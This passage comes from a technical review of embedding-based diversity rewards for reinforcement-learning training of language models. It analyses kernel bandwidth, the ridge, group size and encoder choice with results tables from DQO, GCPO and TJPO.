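The Laplacian result is the most informative because that kernel is very narrow. It equals exp(−d₁), where d₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two embeddings over all 384 dimensions. If the differences are spread fairly evenly over the dimensions, d₁ is about 16 times the Euclidean distance. A cosine of 0.9 then gives a similarity of about 0.001, and even a cosine of 0.99 gives only 0.11. Nearly all correct solutions would count as unrelated and receive almost equal credit, which leaves the plain verifier reward. The exception is groups in which every response is correct, because standardisation enlarges the tiny differences in credit.

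Yet this version scored 48.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO, so graded similarity of meaning seems to explain little of GCPO's lead on this test. Part of the lead may come from looser clipping, because GCPO let a token's probability rise by up to 28% before clipping the update, while the GRPO baseline allowed only 20%.

### Choosing a bandwidth

In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a bandwidth sweep during training. They trained small language models to rewrite prompts for a frozen image generator and measured similarity between the resulting images. They divided each image's reward by its total similarity to the group, as DRA-GRPO does for texts, but with a Gaussian kernel.

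The image embeddings weren't scaled to length 1, and those of images from GRPO-trained models were about 41 apart on average. The second column of the table gives the kernel's value at that distance. The last three columns give results from the sweep, each averaged over five random seeds.

| Bandwidth | Similarity at distance 41 | Vendi score of images | Vendi score of prompts | Match with original prompt |
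|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 9.99 | 1.99 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 14.12 | 3.34 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 18.01 | 2.74 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 19.77 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 12.14 | 2.09 | 0.25 |

With a bandwidth of 10, image diversity was close to the 8.8 to 10.9 that plain GRPO reached in the main experiments. This fits the theory, since almost every image counts as isolated at that bandwidth. Diversity peaked when the bandwidth was about 0.6 times the typical distance.

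However, the location of the peak is uncertain. The prompts were less varied at 20 than at 15 or 25, which suggests considerable noise between runs. The fall from 25 to 30 is also surprisingly steep for a moderate change in the kernel. Shekhawat and colleagues describe image quality as largely unchanged, but the images matched the original prompt least well where they were most varied.

We found no comparable sweep for a reward computed from text embeddings. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) varied the bandwidth of a diversity term that guides sampling from text diffusion models, and found that a broad middle range worked. *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) tested bandwidths of 20, 30 and 40 when choosing among generative models, and its conclusions were the same at all three. Neither test involved training a policy to maximise the score, so the results don't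 show how a policy would exploit a badly chosen bandwidth.

A common rule, the median heuristic, sets h to the median distance between the items. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, use it with a log-determinant to choose varied starting noise for image generators. A pair at the median distance then always has a similarity of exp(−1/2), or 0.61. For embeddings of length 1 the rule gives

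h = √(2(1 − median cosine)).

The bandwidth of 1 in DQO and GCPO thus suits groups with a median cosine similarity of 0.5. If the median is 0.9, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.45.

Lee and colleagues calculate the median once, before optimisation, and keep it fixed. Recalculating it for every group would be a mistake in a training reward. If all the distances in a group halved, the bandwidth would halve too and S would stay the same, so a policy could collapse to near-identical answers without losing any reward.

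They also compared the determinant with a simple sum of similarities, using the same kernel and bandwidth. With five images per prompt, the Vendi score rose from 4.735 without optimisation to 4.801 with the sum and 4.802 with the determinant. The determinant therefore improved only very slightly on the sum, at least for small groups of images.

### Embeddings with a common component

Responses to the same prompt share a topic, so their embeddings point in similar directions. Text encoders can increase this similarity by placing most texts in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* lists anisotropy among the artefacts that may have affected diversity scores in its benchmark.

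A simple model makes the effect clear. Suppose each embedding is √0.8 times a common direction plus √0.2 times a direction v_i of its own, at right angles to the common one. The cosine of two responses is then

0.8 + 0.2 × (v_i · v_j).

Responses with nothing in common beyond the topic have a cosine of 0.8, so the useful range is only from 0.8 to 1. Mean pairwise distance shrinks to a fifth of its value, which a larger weight can correct. Rescaling can't correct the other scores. Four such responses have a Vendi score of 1.80 instead of 4. With the v_i arranged as in groups A and B, the log-determinant scores are 1.86 and 1.90, compared with 2.20 and 2.63 without the common component. The determinant then behaves much like an average distance, as it does with a wide Gaussian kernel.

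Centring subtracts the common component from every embedding and rescales the remainder to length 1. In this model, it fully restores the original range. The common component must come from a fixed reference, such as the average embedding of the untrained model's responses to that prompt. Subtracting the group's own mean would cause the same problem as recalculating the median. In a group of four paraphrases, only small differences in wording would remain, and rescaling would enlarge them until the paraphrases looked like different answers.

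One could also rescale the cosines directly, by replacing c with (c − 0.8)/0.2, but this can produce an invalid similarity matrix. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would get a similarity of −1.5, and its two-by-two matrix would have a determinant of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25.

A Gaussian kernel avoids this risk because the common component cancels from x − y. The distances are √0.2, or about 0.45, times what they would be after centring, so a bandwidth of 0.45 on the raw embeddings has the same effect as 1 on the centred ones. A bandwidth of 1 on the raw embeddings is equivalent to 2.2 on the centred ones, which is wide.

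### The ridge as a second resolution setting

The ridge, the multiple of the identity matrix added to S before taking the determinant, also affects how finely the log-determinant score distinguishes responses. For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues of S are 1 + s and 1 − s, and the score is

log(1 + s + ridge) + log(1 − s + ridge).

The term 1 − s measures how different the responses are. If it is much smaller than the ridge, it hardly affects the score, so a paraphrase scores about the same as an exact copy. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the ridge to a noise floor. The same formula appears in Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting curves, with the variance of the measurement noise in place of the ridge.

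The table shows three effects of a lower ridge. The first two columns of gains are for a pair of responses, and the last is for a group of three identical Lisbon answers and one unrelated Kyoto answer.

| Ridge | Gain from replacing a copy with a paraphrase (s = 0.9) | Gain from replacing the paraphrase with an unrelated answer | Kyoto's lead in leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
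| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 2.01 |

Lowering the ridge penalises copies more, but it also rewards small changes in wording more. The paraphrase gets 21% of the possible gain with a ridge of 1 and 37% with a ridge of 0.1.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained DQO with all three values. Quality is the reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K.

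| Task and diversity weight | Ridge | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 8.77 |
| Dolly, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 6.31 | 8.72 |
| Dolly, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| Dolly, 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly, 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| Dolly, 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| GSM8K, 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
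| GSM8K, 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 77.5 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K, 1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K, 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| GSM8K, 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 78.0 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K, 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

On Dolly with a weight of 1, cutting the ridge from 1 to 0.1 made almost every four-word sequence unique and nearly halved the quality score. This happened because DQO scales the quality reward so that good responses score around 1, and an unusual answer's lead of 2.01 in credit can outweigh the whole difference between a good response and a useless one. On GSM8K with a weight of 2, the same cut lowered accuracy by 13 points.

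A ridge of 0.5 looks better than the default of 1. It increased variety in all four comparisons and raised single-response quality in three of them.

The default setting's pass@1 on Dolly is higher here (6.56) than in the main results (5.92). Two other settings have similar gaps (0.63 and 0.99), but their pass@10 and distinct-4 scores barely change, so the models are probably the same and pass@1 was probably measured differently. Comparisons within the ridge table should still hold, and the fall to 3.44 is far larger than any of these gaps.

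Lowering the ridge has partly the same effect as raising the diversity weight. The difference in score between four identical responses and four unrelated ones is 1.16 with a ridge of 1, 2.20 with 0.5 and 5.88 with 0.1. Halving the ridge should therefore resemble doubling the weight, and the two changes gave similar results on GSM8K.

A weight of 1 with a ridge of 0.1 produces about the same gap as a weight of 5 with a ridge of 1, but the results differ. The model with the lower ridge solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems with one attempt and had a distinct-4 of 0.79, compared with 77.7% and 0.62 for the other model. The lower-ridge model's more varied wording and lower accuracy are what one would expect if a low ridge rewards small differences too much.

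In GCPO's score, log det(I + ηS), η is roughly the inverse of the ridge. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* tested η at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which correspond to ridges of 2, 1 and 0.67. As η increased, rated diversity rose from 2.43 to 2.58 and then 2.62, while pass@1 stayed between 48.2% and 49.0%. This range is too narrow to test whether GCPO would have the same loss of quality as DQO. Wrong answers receive no reward in GCPO whatever the ridge, so a low ridge could only shift reward among correct ones.

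## Group size

With two responses per prompt, the similarity matrix contains a single cosine similarity, c, and every set-level score depends on it alone:

- mean pairwise distance = 1 − c
- log-determinant score (with a ridge of 1) = log(4 − c²)
- Vendi score = exp(entropy of the shares (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2)

When K = 2, all three scores fall as the cosine c between the two responses rises from 0 to 1, so they rank pairs of responses in the same order. They differ only in how much they reward near-copies. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 gets 10% of the possible gain under mean pairwise distance, 21% under the log-determinant and 22% under the Vendi score. Choosing a score at this group size is therefore equivalent to choosing a kernel for the pairwise distance.

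A determinant can detect the structure of a group only from K = 3. With cosines a, b and c between three responses,

det(S + I) = 8 − 2(a² + b² + c²) + 2abc.

A group of two identical responses and one unrelated response (cosines 1, 0, 0) has the same mean distance, 0.667, as a group of three responses with pairwise cosines of 1/3. The log-determinant score is 1.79 for the first group and 2.00 for the second, and the Vendi scores are 1.89 and 2.70. The determinants themselves differ by 1.41, nearly all of which comes from squaring the cosines. The term 2abc, the only one that involves all three responses at once, contributes 0.07, where a, b and c are the three cosines.

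### Ceilings

The Vendi score can't exceed K or the number of embedding dimensions d. The second limit holds because the K by K matrix S/K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a d by d matrix, as Friedman and Dieng point out. An encoder with 384 dimensions doesn't limit the score of a group of eight, but a set of 5,000 texts can't score above 384. If the embeddings span only two dimensions, like those of the travel recommendations on the quarter circle, the score can't exceed 2 at any K. A Gaussian kernel imposes no limit from dimension because it corresponds to an embedding with infinitely many dimensions.

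The minimum and maximum of the log-determinant score both rise with group size. The score runs from 1.61 to 2.77 for groups of four and from 2.20 to 5.55 for groups of eight. Eight copies of one answer score log 9 = 2.20, the same as group A, which contains two unrelated answers given twice each. The maximum mean pairwise distance also depends on the group size K. It is K/(K − 1), which equals 2 for two embeddings pointing in opposite directions and is lower for larger groups because three or more embeddings can't all be opposite to one another.

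### How K changes the target

A policy's expected mean pairwise distance is the same at every group size K, but its expected determinant and expected Vendi score change with K. The table shows the expected scores for a policy that chooses evenly among ten unrelated answers.

| K | Distinct answers in a group | Mean pairwise distance | Log-determinant score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
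| 4 | 3.4 | 0.90 | 2.61 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 0.90 | 4.83 | 5.30 |

Dividing the Vendi score by K doesn't make the rows comparable, because the result falls from 0.95 to 0.84 and then to 0.66.

The Vendi score of the policy itself is 10, and a sample's score approaches that value only when the sample is large. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) studied how large it must be. With cosine similarity, a number of samples proportional to the embedding dimension is enough. For photographs embedded in 768 dimensions, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still growing at 20,000 samples, for both images and paragraphs of text.

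They also prove that the order-2 score converges for every kernel, whatever the dimension. But their bound limits the error in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and at 95% confidence the bound is above 1 for fewer than about 118 samples, so it is uninformative for a GRPO group of eight.

For order 2, a simple way to remove the dependence on K is to use a reward of 1 minus the average of S_ij² over pairs of different responses. The expected value of that average is 1 divided by the order-2 score of the whole policy for any K, so the target stays the same. This reward still ranks group B (0.89) above group A (0.67).

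For the log-determinant and the ordinary Vendi score, K can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose one policy recommends Lisbon and Kyoto half the time each, and another recommends Lisbon 75% of the time and otherwise picks from a huge number of unrelated cities. Each cell gives the first policy's expected score, then the second's.

| K | Mean pairwise distance | Log-determinant score | Vendi score |
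|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.44 | 1.24, 1.22 | 1.50, 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.44 | 2.06, 2.05 | 1.75, 1.86 |
| 8 | 0.50, 0.44 | 3.13, 3.32 | 1.88, 2.24 |

A pair scores low mainly when both responses name the same city, which happens more often with the mostly-Lisbon policy. In a group of eight, the half-and-half policy can name only its two cities, while the mostly-Lisbon policy names Lisbon and, on average, two unusual cities. The reward therefore favors a long tail of rare answers in larger groups and an even split between a few answers in small ones.

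Group size also changes the balance between diversity and quality. DQO adds up the rewards of all K responses, so the diversity gain should be compared per response. The gain from complete collapse to K unrelated answers is 0.14 per response at K = 2, 0.29 at K = 4 and 0.42 at K = 8. Doubling K from 4 to 8 should therefore have roughly the same effect as raising the diversity weight by a factor of 1.4.

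### Rare answers in small groups

The policy can learn directly only from answers that appear in a group. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in 4% of groups of four, 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64. The DQO training runs made three passes over their data, so with K = 4 each prompt received 12 responses, and such an answer had an 11% chance of appearing at least once. The policy may still learn about it indirectly from similar prompts.

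A small group also gives little information about how rare an answer is. Under the log-determinant score at K = 4, a 1% answer earns an average leave-one-out credit of 0.68 and a 10% answer earns 0.61, because each is usually the only one of its kind in the group. At K = 8, the credits are 0.67 and 0.52, so the gap is about twice as wide.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analysed what group size does to rare correct answers under an ordinary verifier reward. Let μ be the probability that a response is correct, and τ the probability that it is correct in one particular rare way. A group changes the policy only if it contains both right and wrong responses. The probability that it does so without containing the rare solution is

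(1 − τ)^K − (μ − τ)^K − (1 − μ)^K.

The first term is the probability that the rare solution is absent. The other two remove groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong. An update on one of the remaining groups typically raises the probability of the common correct solutions and, since probabilities add up to 1, lowers that of the absent one.

The table gives this probability for μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, next to the average results of plain GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B across six mathematics benchmarks.

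| K | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Very small groups often produce no update, large groups usually contain the rare solution, and medium-sized groups are the most harmful. The training results follow the same pattern, although the worst group size in the formula depends on μ and τ, which vary between prompts.

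Plyusov and colleagues attribute the high pass@256 at K = 2 to slow change in the policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because training raised pass@1 from 10.9% to 36.2% and raised pass@256 above the untrained model's 70.5%. They also found that pass@256 can fall in mazes where only one path counts as correct, so a decline doesn't always mean the model has lost alternative solutions.

Their remedy keeps K at 8 and multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of correct responses)^γ, which weakens updates on easy prompts. Pass@1 was 38.6% and pass@256 was 70.3%, close to plain GRPO with four times as many responses. None of these runs used a diversity reward. Adding one would let all-correct groups change the policy, so small groups would lose some of the protection they get when those groups produce no update. The reward would also favour rare solutions, but only when the model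 had already sampled them.

### DQO with two to eight responses

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained DQO with four group sizes and a diversity weight of 1. The quality columns give the reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K.

| Task | Training | Distinct-4 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | PPO, reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | DQO, K = 2 | 0.62 | 5.71 | 8.13 |
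| Dolly | DQO, K = 4 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| Dolly | DQO, K = 6 | 0.76 | 5.71 | 8.83 |
| Dolly | DQO, K = 8 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 8.64 |
| GSM8K | GRPO, reward only | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | DQO, K = 2 | 0.40 | 73.9 | 90.3 |
| GSM8K | DQO, K = 4 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | DQO, K = 6 | 0.44 | 76.5 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | DQO, K = 8 | 0.47 | 74.9 | 90.8 |

Variety rises with K, the number of responses per prompt, on both tasks. On Dolly, training with K = 2 gave slightly less varied wording than training on the reward alone, which fits the weak incentive at that group size.

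On GSM8K, single-response accuracy was 2.9 points below GRPO at K = 2 and 1.9 points below at K = 8. These losses may be noise, because differences of two or three points between runs seem to be common. With K fixed at 4, accuracy rose from 74.6% at a diversity weight of 0.5 to 77.7% at a weight of 5, when it should have fallen if diversity reduced accuracy.

Comparing group size with the diversity weight supports the estimate that going from four responses to eight has about the same effect as multiplying the weight by 1.4. On Dolly, K = 8 and a weight of 1.5 at K = 4 both gave a distinct-4 of 0.79, and on GSM8K they gave 0.47 and 0.48. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the weight before the group size, since a larger weight needs no extra responses. But distinct-4 measures wording, so it can't show whether larger groups produced the longer tail of different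 answers that the theory predicts.

Group size may also help to explain why three cities made up 86% of the recommendations from the determinant version of DQO. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues give K = 4 for their main experiments but don't state K for the city experiment, so this is only a hypothesis. Group size can't be the full explanation. If the cities were unrelated and K was 4, the trained model's mix would get 62% of the possible log-determinant gain, while an even spread over the same eleven cities would get 87%. Differences in reward between cities, the KL penalty or too little training could also have kept the model from spreading its recommendations more evenly.

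Retraining with K = 8 or 16, and adjusting the weight to keep the balance with quality, would test the hypothesis. If it is right, the version trained on the determinant should name more cities, while the version trained on pairwise distance should name about as many as before, because its target doesn't depend on K.

### What larger groups cost

Determinants and eigenvalues take on the order of K³ operations, or about 260,000 for 64 responses. Leave-one-out credit for the log-determinant doesn't require a new determinant for each response. The credit of response i equals

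−log of entry (i, i) of the inverse of S + I,

so one matrix inversion provides all K credits. The Vendi score has no equally simple shortcut, and recomputing the eigenvalues without each response takes about K⁴ operations, or 17 million for K = 64. That is still very little next to running a language model.

Exact Shapley credit is the exception because the number of operations grows exponentially with the number of correct responses, from about 270 million for 16 to 140 trillion for 32. Larger groups therefore need the random-order estimator. At K = 8, exact credits made GCPO's training steps only about 1% longer than GRPO's, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* measured almost the same overhead for DIVER, another method that rewards diversity.

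Most of the extra compute for a larger group goes to generating the responses. The policy generates each one token by token, up to 8,192 tokens in the GCPO runs, while the encoder is a much smaller model that processes a finished text in one pass. Doubling K doubles the generation compute per step unless each step uses fewer prompts.

With a pairwise reward, using smaller groups and more prompts may not hurt performance. When Gao and colleagues trained a model to match survey answers with a fixed total of responses per step, Team-GRPO did about equally well with two, four and eight responses per prompt. There is more reason to use larger groups with a log-determinant or Vendi reward, because the group size K also determines how many different answers the reward encourages the policy to keep.

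## Which differences an embedding registers

Whatever the kernel, ridge or group size, the diversity reward depends on distances between the encoder's embeddings. Training therefore rewards any difference between responses that increases those distances, even if a reader would consider the answers the same.

Developers usually train a general sentence encoder on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that the embeddings of each pair lie close together and those of unrelated texts lie further apart. Unrelated texts mostly differ in topic, so the encoder has to represent topic well. Two proofs of one theorem share a topic, so this training does not require the encoder to place an induction far from a proof by contradiction. The distance may still be large if the proofs use different vocabulary, but a new idea in familiar words may hardly change the embedding.

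Length and format can affect an embedding more than the idea does. The main DQO and GCPO runs used an encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which computes a vector for each token and averages them. Suppose two proofs share 90% of their text, and the average vectors of the shared part and the two differing parts are equal in length and at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of the proofs is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the pair gets only 3% of the possible gain in the log-determinant score. If half the text differs, the cosine is 0.5 and the pair gets 78%. Real token vectors depend on their context, so one changed line also affects the vectors around it. Even so, a change throughout the response, such as bullet points instead of prose, may well move the average further than a different key step.

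By default, this encoder also discards everything after the first 256 tokens. GCPO allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. If its runs kept the default, the reward compared only the openings of long solutions.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* illustrates the difference between new ideas and new wording with a counting problem about colouring the edges of a two-by-two grid. One GCPO solution splits into cases by the number of red interior edges. Another works column by column and combines the counts for the two halves. A DQO solution uses the same casework as the first, but writes out factorials and restates steps. Both methods use the same encoder by default, so the encoder alone can't explain why GCPO produced new ideas and DQO produced new wording. Three selected solutions can't show how often either happens.

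The same paper calls embedding similarity an imperfect proxy for diversity of reasoning. Neither it nor the DQO paper tests whether embeddings are further apart for solutions that use different strategies than for solutions that use the same one. Researchers could test this by having people sort a few hundred solutions by strategy, then comparing the embedding distances within and between strategies.

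### A benchmark with known answers

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* tests diversity measures on data whose diversity is known in advance. It sorts 21 measures into four families. Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, combine distances directly. Geometry-based measures, including the log-determinant, describe the space that the embeddings occupy. Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi score, describe how evenly the embeddings spread. Graph-based measures treat the texts as points in a network, where the length of each link is the distance between the two texts it joins.

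The benchmark separates three components of diversity. For travel advice, variety would be the number of cities, balance would be how evenly the recommendations cover them, and disparity would be how different the cities are from one another. Each test has five datasets of 10,000 items in which only one component changes:

- Variety rises from 10 categories to 50.
- Balance ranges from equal shares to one category with half of the items.
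- Disparity rises as the same number of categories comes from 10 to 50 broader domains.

A measure's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct ordering, averaged over five random seeds. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

On simulated clusters of vectors, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant and the Vendi score, scored at least 0.9 on every component. No measure did so in the second test, which used Wikipedia sentences with article topics as categories and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the encoder. The table gives the best measure in each family, with its correlation averaged over the three components.

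| Measure | What it calculates | Correlation on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | How evenly each text's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia | Squared distances from texts to the centres of their clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Average distance to the nearest other text | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of unrelated texts | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance scored about half as high as it had on simulated data, and the benchmark paper advises against using it. The logarithm of the order-2 Vendi score did better on all three components. That score also uses only pairs but squares their similarities, so the result supports the earlier argument that squaring removes part of the weakness of a plain average. The log-determinant's correlation on disparity dropped from 1.00 to 0.24.

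The log-determinant result may not carry over to DQO. The benchmark used a ridge of 0.000001, whereas DQO uses 1. It also embedded 10,000 sentences in 384 dimensions, so at least 9,616 eigenvalues were zero, while a group of four responses to an open question usually has no zero eigenvalues.

Graph entropy, the winning measure, would also make a poor reward for small groups. It divides each text's distances by their sum before taking the entropy, so only the relative sizes of the distances matter. Four paraphrases at a distance of 0.01 from one another get the same score as four unrelated answers at a distance of 1, so a policy could collapse almost completely without losing any reward. The Vendi score, the benchmark's second recommendation overall, doesn't have this problem.

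The benchmark mainly tests whether embeddings separate Wikipedia topics such as prisons and tea culture. Its labels are imperfect, since 17.9% of a checked sample of 750 sentences contained no evidence of their assigned topic. Responses to one prompt nearly always share a topic, so a diversity reward has to detect smaller differences among them. Good results on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that an encoder can separate responses by strategy.

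### Changing the encoder

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the DQO runs with other encoders. They again measured quality by the reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K.

| Task | Encoder | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.72 | 5.75 | 8.57 |
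| Dolly | gte-small | 0.68 | 5.89 | 8.50 |
| GSM8K | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.39 | 76.5 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.39 | 77.4 | 90.4 |

The story-writing results were just as close. On news summaries, the single-response score ranged from 10.39 to 11.08 and was highest with the default encoder.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* compared the default encoder, which has 22 million parameters, with four that have about 110 million. Across the five encoders, GCPO's pass@1 on AIME 2025 ranged from 48.6% to 49.0%, and diversity as rated by a language model from 2.53 to 2.62 out of 10. The average over 16 attempts also varied by less than 0.4 points. Random sampling alone would normally spread five such averages over more than a point, so the close agreement is partly luck and doesn't precisely measure the encoder's effect.

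Both papers conclude that their methods are robust to the choice of encoder. This supports using a small, fast one, but it doesn't show that the encoders measure the right differences. All of them are general text encoders with similar training aims. If they all place two different proofs close together because the proofs share most of their words, switching encoders won't correct the mistake. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* argues that competent encoders preserve the relative angles between solutions, but encoders that agree on those angles could still share the same errors.

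GCPO's pass@1 was still 48.4% with a Laplacian kernel that treated nearly all correct solutions as unrelated. If removing most of the information in the embeddings changes pass@1 so little, replacing one encoder with another can't be a demanding test. A run with random vectors would be more informative, because it would show how much of GCPO's gain depends on meaning.

The benchmark shows that results can depend heavily on the encoder. The measures couldn't track diversity of topic with an encoder trained to represent writing style. Mean pairwise distance also performed inconsistently across encoders for meaning. It was weak on variety and balance with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong on balance but weak on variety with e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

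### Do people see the difference?

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small human study of DQO. They chose 18 prompts, five from each of three tasks and three from news summaries, and collected four responses to each prompt from the DQO model and four from the model trained on reward alone. Participants saw the two sets in random order and scored from 0 to 1 which was more diverse, with higher scores favouring DQO.

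DQO's average score was 0.66, and it scored above 0.5 on 17 of the 18 prompts and exactly 0.5 on the other. This is evidence that training on embedding distances can produce variety that people notice, because the participants judged the texts, not the embeddings.

However, the study compares two models and doesn't test the distances themselves. It can't show whether people perceive more diversity in groups with higher log-determinant scores, or whether they responded to content, tone or layout. It also omits the version of DQO trained on mean pairwise distance, so it gives no reason to prefer the determinant. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

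The study's main purpose was to validate GPT-4o-mini as a judge of diversity. The judge's scores also favoured DQO, averaging 0.67, and Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues describe them as highly correlated with the participants' scores. The correlation across their 18 published pairs is only 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.74. Without the one prompt on which both scores were lowest, it falls to 0.25. The two sets of scores agree on which model is more diverse overall, but the data don't show that they agree on which prompts have the largest differences.

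### Features chosen by the user

One can avoid using an encoder by choosing in advance which differences should count, as *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* does with TJPO's lists of statistics.

For ALFWorld, the paper defines two such lists, called descriptors. One gives the share of an agent's actions that belong to each of 15 types, such as opening, cleaning or looking. The other gives the share of its moves that go to each location. If an agent makes three moves, one each to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, those locations each get 1/3 and the others get 0.

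The table compares GiGPO, a GRPO-style method, with pairwise versions of TJPO, which extends GiGPO. The TJPO versions use a diversity weight of 0.3. The two penalties make the GiGPO model less likely to repeat tokens during generation and require no further training. The distances cover only successful attempts.

| Method | Success (%) | Distance between action types | Distance between locations |
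|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| GiGPO, presence penalty | 90.8 | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| GiGPO, repetition penalty | 92.3 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| TJPO, action types | 86.8 | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO, locations | 90.5 | 0.060 | 0.132 |

Each descriptor increased the kind of variety it measures by more than half and the other kind by about a fifth. Discouraging repeated tokens barely increased either. The fall in success rate from 91.6% to 90.5% could be sampling error, because each figure comes from 1,024 attempts and has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The fall to 86.8% is too large to be sampling error, though differences between training runs may have contributed.

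The extra variety in locations included new routes. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent trained with GiGPO took the same route in seven of eight attempts. The agent trained with TJPO used three different routes, one of them a step shorter, and succeeded every time. At a diversity weight of 0.5, successful attempts with TJPO averaged 8.1 steps, compared with 9.2 for GiGPO, so the agents weren't earning the bonus through detours.

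The paper also tested TJPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One descriptor counted pairs of consecutive moves, such as up followed by left, and the other counted visits to each cell of a seven-by-seven grid. The distance rose from 0.015 to 0.068 with the first descriptor and from 0.009 to 0.052 with the second. The models solved 84.3% and 80.6% of the puzzles, respectively.

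The determinant versions roughly doubled or tripled their own scores on ALFWorld, with success rates of 91.6% for action types and 87.8% for locations. However, they probably trained mostly on pairwise credits because of the choice of kernel. The similarity of two attempts is exp(−squared distance/10), and two lists of shares can't have a squared distance above 2, so even attempts with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.82. TJPO switches to pairwise differences when the determinant is below 10⁻¹⁰, and eight equally spaced attempts would have to be about 0.53 apart to exceed that threshold. A narrower kernel would have allowed a fairer test of the determinant.

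### A practical test of the variety

The strongest evidence for TJPO comes from tests that changed the conditions after training. The tests used 15 ALFWorld tasks, each with two usable kinds of location. In one condition, one kind was unavailable, and the agent found out only when it tried to use it. In the other, the instructions forbade one kind, but the agent could still use it. Each task appeared twice per condition, once for each kind of location, with eight attempts each time.

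| Condition | GiGPO success (%) | TJPO success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| One kind of location forbidden | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| One kind of location unavailable | 77.9 | 85.4 |

The model trained with a location weight of 0.5 gained 8.3 points under user constraints and 7.5 under disruptions, but lost 1.7 points on the original tasks. An attempt under a constraint counted as successful only if the agent finished the task without visiting a forbidden location.

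Random variation can't easily explain success under the constraints. An agent that ignored the instruction and used only one kind of location in each attempt would comply half the time on average, however often it chose each kind, because the test forbids each kind equally often. Both models did much better than that, so they must have responded to the instruction. TJPO's training seems to have made it easier to switch to the other kind of location.

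Descriptors also have weaknesses, but the user can see them beforehand. The location descriptor records how often an agent visits each place but not the order, so two very different plans with the same visit counts have a distance of 0. It can also give a high score to a minor change. In a task that involved cleaning a ladle, two of eight TJPO attempts fetched the ladle from a countertop instead of the dining table, and the mean distance rose from 0 to 0.28. A larger problem is that many tasks have no obvious list of features. Household agents leave a record of locations and actions, but it is much harder to decide what to count in a proof.

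### Judgements by a language model or classifier

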